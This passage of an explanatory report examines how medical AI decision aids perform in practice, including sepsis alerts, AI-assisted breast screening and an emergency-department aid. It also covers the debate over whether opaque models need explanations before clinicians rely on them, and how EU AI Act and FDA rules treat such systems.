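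Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about feedback. Their broader analysis, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, reexamined the 74 papers behind the pooled result that people working with AI do worse than the better of the two alone. Only ten papers included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. The typical study had one session, no practice and about 30 cases, which gave people little chance to learn when the AI was wrong.

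The table shows how people working with AI compared with the better of the two alone, in standard deviations.

| Conditions | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 | +0.12 |
| With AI explanations | −0.31 | +0.30 |

Feedback made no clear difference without explanations. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can use outcomes to check how reliable the AI is. This would fit the many disappointing experiments on explanations, most of which gave no feedback. However, only 24 of the 370 results came from conditions with both explanations and feedback, and the uncertainty around the +0.30 includes zero. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so those that provided it may have differed in other ways.

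The two findings are compatible if the form of the feedback matters. Berger and colleagues note that people learn well when feedback is prompt and accurate and they can see features that predict the answer. In the drug experiment, feedback was prompt, but the only feature on the screen was a worthless label, and the physicians' decisions determined which outcomes they saw.

The X-ray aid has a similar problem. If the aid and the physician both miss a pneumonia, the patient goes home, and the physician may never hear that another hospital later admitted the patient. The hospital could send each physician a monthly table of final diagnoses, grouped by the aid's answer and the physician's decision. To fill in missing outcomes, a nurse could phone a random sample of patients who went home.

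### A sepsis alert with too many false alarms

The Epic Sepsis Model shows what can happen when hospitals install a decision aid without testing it locally. Epic, which supplies electronic health records, sells the model to warn staff that a patient may be developing sepsis. According to *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, earlier research on admitted patients found that the first version, at its standard thresholds, identified only 33% of patients with sepsis, and only 12% of its alerts were correct.

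Suppose 70 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis. At those rates, staff would get alerts for about 192 patients, 23 with sepsis and 169 without. The other 47 patients with sepsis would get no alert. Better staff training or a clearer screen would not make the alert detect them. They are missed largely because the model is not good enough, although a hospital could catch more cases by lowering the alert threshold and accepting more false alarms.

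The first version of Epic's model was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about the patient and converts the total into a probability. The opacity of deep networks therefore played no part here. Anyone with the weights could have followed the calculation, but Epic kept the model proprietary. Even with the weights, a hospital would have needed its own patients' outcomes to learn how often the alerts were right.

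The second version ranks patients better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems. The AUC, the chance that a patient with sepsis scores higher than one without it, ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. But results varied widely between institutions, and staff received a great many alerts, few of which were correct.

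A good model can produce mostly false alarms when the condition is rare. If 20 of 1,000 patients have sepsis and an alert catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of the others, it produces 16 true alerts and 98 false ones, so only 14% are correct. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a similar figure, 14.5%, for the second version of the model it evaluated, counting each hospital stay once.

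But the model keeps updating its score during a patient's stay, and staff must respond to each alert as it comes. When the researchers judged each prediction separately, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and only about one alert in 25 was right. If checking an alert takes five minutes, staff spend about two hours on checks for each correct alert. A hospital that looked only at the 0.86 would not expect this workload.

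Much of the second version's problem comes from the rarity of sepsis, the modest accuracy of individual predictions, and the way hospitals deliver the alerts. The four-system study recommends local validation, procedures for handling false alarms, and rules for silencing alerts. For example, the software could hold back repeat alerts for a few hours after a nurse assesses the patient. This would reduce the workload without changing the model, but it could delay help for a patient who gets worse in those hours, so the hospital would have to test the rule too.

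Other products from the same supplier also need local tests. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's models separated high-risk from low-risk patients less well in outside studies than in the company's own figures, and that the results varied greatly.

### One radiologist or two

In standard breast screening in Sweden, two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) instead used an AI risk score to send scans with low or intermediate risk to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes. The software, a convolutional network called Transpara, also gave the radiologists decision support, including marks on suspicious areas.

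*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of scans went to one reader. For every 100 women, standard screening takes 200 readings, while the new procedure takes 90 + 2 × 10 = 110, a reduction of 45%. The measured reduction was 44.2%, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. In the trial, the new procedure also found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading.

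*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for nearly 106,000 women randomly assigned to one of the two procedures. The results cover interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening and before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
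| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes this as 12% fewer interval cancers, 82 compared with 93. That difference could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that the rate with AI was no more than 20% higher, and it did, with the interval's upper limit of 18% just below that threshold.

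The higher share of cancers found at screening is statistically significant, but most of the rise comes from the extra cancers detected. If interval cancers had fallen to 1.55 per 1,000 while detection stayed at 5.0, the share would have been 76%, so the fall in interval cancers accounts for about a third of the gain. Earlier detection probably helps many of these women, but some of the extra cancers might never have caused symptoms. Finding those would raise the share without benefiting anyone.

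The result depended on both the procedure and the model. The procedure saved work by sending most scans to one radiologist instead of two. Using the same software as an extra opinion on top of two radiologists would have saved no readings. The model made the saving safe by selecting scans in which cancer was less common. Sending a random 90% of scans to one radiologist would have saved just as much work, but cancers would have been as common among those scans as among the rest. Because the trial compared complete procedures, it cannot show how much of the extra detection came from the marks and how much from giving high-risk scans two readers.

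Other trials assigned the work differently. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial, AI replaced one of two radiologists, and detection was about 4% higher. In AI-STREAM, a Korean study in which each scan normally has one reader, AI support raised detection by 13.8%. The review that describes these trials calculated an average effect but advises against using it, because the trials were designed to answer different questions.

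Many Swedish regions have begun to introduce AI-supported screening. Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, told Lund University that starting is "a rather low bar" because it mainly requires connecting the software to existing systems. That may be true for clinics that copy the trial's procedure with similar patients and equipment. But a clinic elsewhere would still have to check the risk scores on its own scans, because the trial recruited women at four sites in southwest Sweden (*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, 2025). England began a larger trial in November 2026, which is expected to include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

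### An aid that doctors stopped opening

The breast radiologists saw the AI's score as part of their normal work, but doctors in a 2026 emergency-department trial had to choose to open the aid. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes the trial of SHAKED, a decision aid built on several language models. One of two parallel units had the aid for four weeks, and the study followed 1,138 patients. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate.

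Doctors' use of the aid fell from 68% to 30% over the study. Within a shift, the odds of a doctor opening it fell by 28% with each additional hour on duty. At that rate, a doctor with a 60% chance of opening the aid at the start of a shift (odds of 1.5) would have a 29% chance after four hours (odds of 1.5 × 0.72⁴ = 0.40) and about a 10% chance after eight.

Patients stayed 4.9 hours on average in both units. Consultations were 9.4 minutes shorter in the unit with the aid, but the difference could be due to chance (p = .077). Low use makes any benefit harder to detect. If opening the aid saved 20 minutes per patient, but doctors opened it for only 30% of patients, the average saving would be 6 minutes.

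Yesil attributes the decline to fatigue and to an interface that added work. Both are plausible, but later hours may also be more crowded, and the novelty may have worn off over four weeks. The 99 appropriate outputs make inaccuracy an unlikely cause, but they don't show that the aid was useful. If an appropriate output contains nothing new to a busy doctor, the doctor is right to skip it. The odds that doctors used the aid were about three times as high for radiology consultations, which suggests that they used it when they expected it to be worth the time.

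The department could test whether the extra step was the problem by placing the output in the patient's record automatically on some shifts. If doctors still ignored the output, the department could offer the aid only for radiology consultations. The hospital with the X-ray aid should include the last hours of night shifts in its trial, because a test at the start of a shift could greatly overestimate how often physicians will use the aid.

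## Must a model be explainable before people may rely on it?

Suppose the X-ray aid passes every stage of the hospital's test plan, and physicians miss fewer cases of pneumonia with it than without it. But nobody can explain why it gave one patient a score of 0.05 and another 0.80. People disagree about whether the hospital may use it. Some think anyone responsible for a decision must be able to examine the reasons for it. Others think good test results are enough. A third group thinks hospitals should use only models simple enough to understand, and a fourth thinks staff can get to know an opaque system by working with it.

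### Reasons for the person who answers for the decision

In 2024 the US Federation of State Medical Boards wrote that physicians who use AI "should be held accountable for any harms that occur." Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, points out that the same policy accepts that a physician may be unable to explain how a complex system reached its recommendation. The physician must still justify the decision. It seems unfair to blame people for following advice they could not examine. If a patient with a score of 0.05 goes home and dies, the physician also needs more than the number to explain to the family why going home seemed safe.

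The people affected by a decision need reasons too. If a bank confuses a loan applicant with someone else, the applicant can correct the mistake only after learning that the other person's debts counted against the application.

A score given without an explanation is hard to dispute. Barot (2024), writing for the research lab of France's data protection authority, argues in *Predicting without explaining, or when algorithmic opacity muddies the waters* that a user would usually have to repeat the calculation behind a score to propose a better one. Barot also describes a 1999 experiment by Goodwin and Fildes in which people given reliable marketing forecasts mostly ignored them or made them worse by adjusting them.

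On the other side, a physician can justify a decision without explaining the model. Even without knowing why the aid produced 0.80, the physician can explain why this patient needs antibiotics by citing the fever, the lung sounds and the white patch. Doctors already act on blood tests whose chemistry they could not describe. An explanation of the model may not help them much, because post hoc explanations can misrepresent what drove the output.

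This reply works only when the physician has other evidence. The case for requiring an explanation is strongest when there is little other evidence, as when a model uses forty measurements to predict which patients will develop sepsis in two days. No examination can confirm the prediction yet, so the physician has little to rely on except the model's past record.

Holding physicians responsible also does not enable them to catch errors. Ashoo describes a September 2026 study in which junior clinicians found only 15.8% of the false statements in medical information written by GPT-4o. In a randomized trial of physicians with 20 hours of AI training, those who saw error-prone advice were right 76% of the time, compared with 90% in the control group. Barot concludes that the organization using a system and the company designing it should share responsibility. That seems right, since only the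 designer can fix the model and only the hospital can give its staff time to check it.

### Drugs that worked before anyone knew why

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argued that people may rely on systems that have been tested but not explained. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it worked, and they have long treated bipolar disorder with lithium, although its mechanism is still uncertain. Other treatments were supported by plausible theories but turned out to be useless or harmful. London therefore wants regulators to ask for evidence that a system is accurate and reliable at a defined task, and not to insist on an explanation.

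The Swedish breast screening trial fits this argument. It showed that radiologists could read far fewer scans without a large rise in missed cancers. That result holds whether or not anyone can explain the software's risk scores.

But evidence about a model goes out of date sooner than evidence about a drug. A drug's molecule stays the same from year to year, whereas a supplier can replace a model overnight and a new scanner can change its input. A hospital that relies on London's argument therefore has to keep testing the model.

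A more serious difference is that a drug trial measures what happens to patients who take the drug, while many tests of AI measure only whether the output matches old records. A model can pass such a test and still be dangerous once doctors act on it.

### Why a model rated asthma patients as low risk

Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe such a model in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). In the mid-1990s, a US project trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. A neural network did best, with an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a weighted sum.

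Another model learned readable rules from the same records. One of its rules was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

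Some invented numbers show why this is dangerous. Suppose 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die if they get intensive care and 20% die if they are at home. If nearly all of them got intensive care, the records show a death rate of about 5%, so a model that outputs 0.05 is well calibrated. It has estimated

P(death | asthma, usual care),

but a doctor who is thinking of sending the patient home needs

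P(death | asthma, treated at home).

If the hospital sent home everyone with a score below 0.06, about 200 of every 1,000 such patients would die instead of 50. More records from the same hospitals would not reveal the problem, because those patients had intensive care too.

The project's researchers decided not to use the neural network on patients. They could have corrected it for asthma, but they worried that it had learned other dangerous patterns that nobody had noticed. They used logistic regression instead, despite its lower accuracy.

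London could reply that the model had passed the wrong test. A randomized trial that used the model's scores to decide whom to admit would have measured the right outcome, but it would have revealed the fault through extra deaths, whereas the researchers found it by reading a rule.

### When a readable model is accurate enough

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should be made with models built to be understandable. She reasons that a separate explanation could replace an opaque model if it matched the model in every case. Otherwise, the explanation is wrong about some cases, and the user can't tell which.

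Caruana and colleagues built a readable model of this kind for the pneumonia data. It calculates

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where β₀ is a constant, each fᵢ is a curve for one fact about the patient, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ is a small map for a pair of facts. Training can give the curves and maps almost any shape, so the model can fit patterns that a weighted sum would miss. A doctor can look at every one of them. The asthma pattern appeared again, along with similar ones for chest pain and heart disease.

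This model reached an AUC of about 0.86, slightly above the 0.85 of a random forest, which combines many decision trees and is much harder to read. The more readable model was no less accurate in that comparison, though the paper did not include a new neural network.

Doctors can also edit the model, for example by setting the asthma curve to zero. This edit removes the misleading benefit but does not supply the true risk of treating these patients at home, which the records do not contain. Another item, such as an inhaler prescription, could carry the same pattern.

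Rudin compares COMPAS, a commercial program that some US courts use to predict reoffending, with a list of three rules based on age, sex and past offenses. COMPAS can draw on more than 130 factors and its formula is secret, but the three rules predicted new arrests about as well on data from Florida. Rudin argues that simple and complex models often perform about equally well on carefully prepared tables of meaningful facts.

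A readable formula for X-rays needs features such as "white patch", which a program must first extract from the image because the brightness of a single pixel means nothing by itself. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), by Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, describes a compromise. A network first predicts findings that doctors can name, and a simpler model then calculates the answer from those findings alone. On knee X-rays, this method graded arthritis about as accurately as an ordinary network. Doctors could also correct a finding and see how the grade changed.

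An X-ray aid built this way could report a white patch, a blurred heart border and an enlarged heart, and then show how each affected the probability of pneumonia. The physician could check each finding on the image. But radiologists would first have to label thousands of training images with these findings, and how the aid got from pixels to "white patch" would remain opaque. The aid also couldn't use any helpful evidence outside the labeled findings. No model that people can read matches a language model's ability to answer free-form questions.

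Even a formula that anyone can read may not help the person using it. In the experiment on New York apartments, people who saw the model's formula were worse at noticing its large mistakes. Researchers and doctors found the asthma rule because they examined the model before any hospital used it, when they had time to ask where the pattern came from.

A hospital buying a model for tabular data should therefore ask the supplier to test a readable model on the same patients. If the two are about equally accurate, the readable model is the better choice, because staff can check it for faults like the asthma rule. For images, requiring readable models could mean giving up software that has done well in large trials.

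### What dog handlers know about their dogs

*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) proposes that people who work with opaque systems in war or medicine should think of themselves as handlers, like soldiers who work with dogs. A handler cannot see into the dog's mind but trains with it, learns when it is likely to misbehave, decides when to let it off the leash, and remains responsible for what it does.

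Wood argues that trust has never required transparency, since people trust one another without seeing into one another's minds. Wood builds on research by Malle and Ullman, who found that people talking about trust may mean that someone is reliable, capable, sincere or ethical. In Wood's example, an opaque weapons system hits its targets in every test and holds fire when civilians are near. People could reasonably call it capable and reliable, and perhaps even ethical, without knowing how it works.

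Familiarity can also give people knowledge they cannot put into words. Pilots and tank commanders sometimes sense that something is wrong with their machine before they can say what. Wood notes that pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows more about why animals behave as they do.

That example also points to the argument's main weakness, which is that trust can grow faster than the ability to predict. Wood concedes that owners are not always better at predicting what their pets will do, and that handlers also need some technical knowledge. In the drug experiment by Vinas and colleagues, physicians saw the outcomes of 60 patients and still believed in worthless labels.

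Physicians may also find it harder to learn when to rely on an opaque model than handlers do with a dog. A handler can usually see that a dog is tired or frightened, but an X-ray model can output a score of 0.99 for a kind of image that was not in its training data. An update can also change how the model behaves while its name stays the same, so the physician may have to learn again when to rely on it, as a handler would with a new dog.

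People also learn about rare errors slowly through ordinary work. If the aid is right 95% of the time and a physician reads 20 scans a shift, the aid makes one error per shift on average, and the physician may never hear about it. Practicing on selected examples can teach more. Barot describes a 2022 experiment by Mozannar and colleagues in which people practiced with cases chosen to show where a question-answering model was reliable and where it was confidently wrong. Afterward, they were better at deciding when to leave a question to the model. This gives the handler approach some support, provided that someone first finds the model's weak points and builds the training around them.

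### What EU and US rules require

The rules that apply most directly to opaque decision aids mainly require information about a system's limits. EU rules also require a person who can overrule the system.

| Rule | Explanation | Information about limits | Person able to overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Only "where applicable" | Yes | Instructions must describe human oversight |
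| EU AI Act, Article 14 | No, but overseers must be able to interpret the output | Yes | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Yes, for the person affected | No | No |
| US test of independent review | Yes, of the basis for the advice | Yes | Assumes that the clinician decides |

Articles 13 and 14, which cover "high-risk" systems, do not apply yet because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July 2026. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems in the areas listed in the Act's Annex III, including hiring, education and law enforcement. They will apply from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, such as medical devices. The X-ray aid would normally belong to this second group.

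Many older systems will be exempt from the requirements for longer. A high-risk system already on the market when the requirements start to apply to it must comply only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. If a supplier starts selling the X-ray aid in 2027 and retrains it in 2029, its duty to comply will depend largely on whether the retraining counts as a significant change.

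The European Commission's *Article 13* requires a system to be transparent enough for the organization using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must give the system's tested accuracy and any known circumstances that could affect it. When appropriate, they must also give its performance for particular groups of people. A supplier that knows the X-ray aid does worse on portable scans would therefore have to disclose this. The requirement to describe the system's ability to explain its output is qualified by "where applicable", so a supplier can probably comply without offering heatmaps or written reasons.

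The Act's introduction suggests a stronger duty. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 72* identifies opacity as a concern and calls for users to be able to "understand how the AI system works". But recitals only guide the interpretation of the articles, and requiring users to understand every step of a deep network would rule out most image models.

According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its capacities and limits and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system, as The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.14* summarizes.

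A button that rejects the aid's advice would be part of compliance, but it does not ensure that anyone will notice when the advice is wrong. Knowing about automation bias may not ensure it either, since the trained physicians in the randomized trial still followed bad recommendations. The planted errors in the hospital's simulation would give better evidence of whether people notice bad advice.

Article 86 is the only one of the three that gives individuals a right to an explanation. The right covers most Annex III systems. It applies when an organization bases a decision on a system's output, the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on a person, and that person believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, the organization must clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

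An employer might tell a rejected applicant that software ranked 200 applications, that a recruiter read only the top 50, and that the applicant came 140th. This explains the software's role, but it is less clear whether the employer must also explain the rank. If the model is opaque, the employer may not know why the applicant ranked 140th. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from European consumer groups, argues that people must learn enough, including which of their data the system used, to recognize a violation of their rights and challenge the decision.

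The right has applied since August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists the rules for classifying systems as high-risk among those postponed to December 2027, so it is uncertain whether anyone can use the right before then. Patients could seldom use it against the X-ray aid in any case, because Annex III covers systems for emergency triage but not ordinary diagnosis.

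EU data protection law also gives people a right to information about automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to a person's data, and that providing a complex formula is not enough. This right mainly concerns decisions made without meaningful human involvement, so it would rarely apply when a physician examines the patient and makes the decision.

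According to the US Food and Drug Administration's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (final version, January 2026), software that advises clinicians is exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. One is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

The X-ray aid cannot qualify, however well its output is explained, because another condition excludes software that analyzes medical images. Its supplier has to convince FDA that the aid is safe and effective, and an opaque model can meet that requirement. This is close to London's position, except that FDA clears many devices because they are similar to ones already on the market, without a trial of patient outcomes.

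The FDA's 2025 draft guidance for AI-enabled devices treats transparency and explainability as important factors in showing safety and effectiveness, according to DLA Piper (2025). The agency had not finalized the guidance by October 2026, when Taylor (2026) reported that it hoped to do so over the coming year.

For software that uses other medical information, such as symptoms and laboratory results, FDA recommends a plain-language account of how the developers built and tested it. The account should describe the data, so that clinicians can judge whether their patients are similar, and identify groups for which the software is untested or unreliable. For each patient, the software should show the relevant facts and point out missing or unexpected values. FDA adds that clinicians benefit from seeing how the software's logic applied to the patient. FDA does not exclude machine learning, but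 suppliers of opaque models will find this hard to show.

Software for urgent decisions fails FDA's test of independent review because the agency considers it unlikely that clinicians will have time to examine the basis for the advice. A better explanation therefore cannot exempt an emergency alert from device regulation. For example, FDA does not intend to enforce device rules for some software that predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it regulates the same software as a device if it predicts an event within 24 hours. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) notes that the agency has still not defined when a decision is "time critical".
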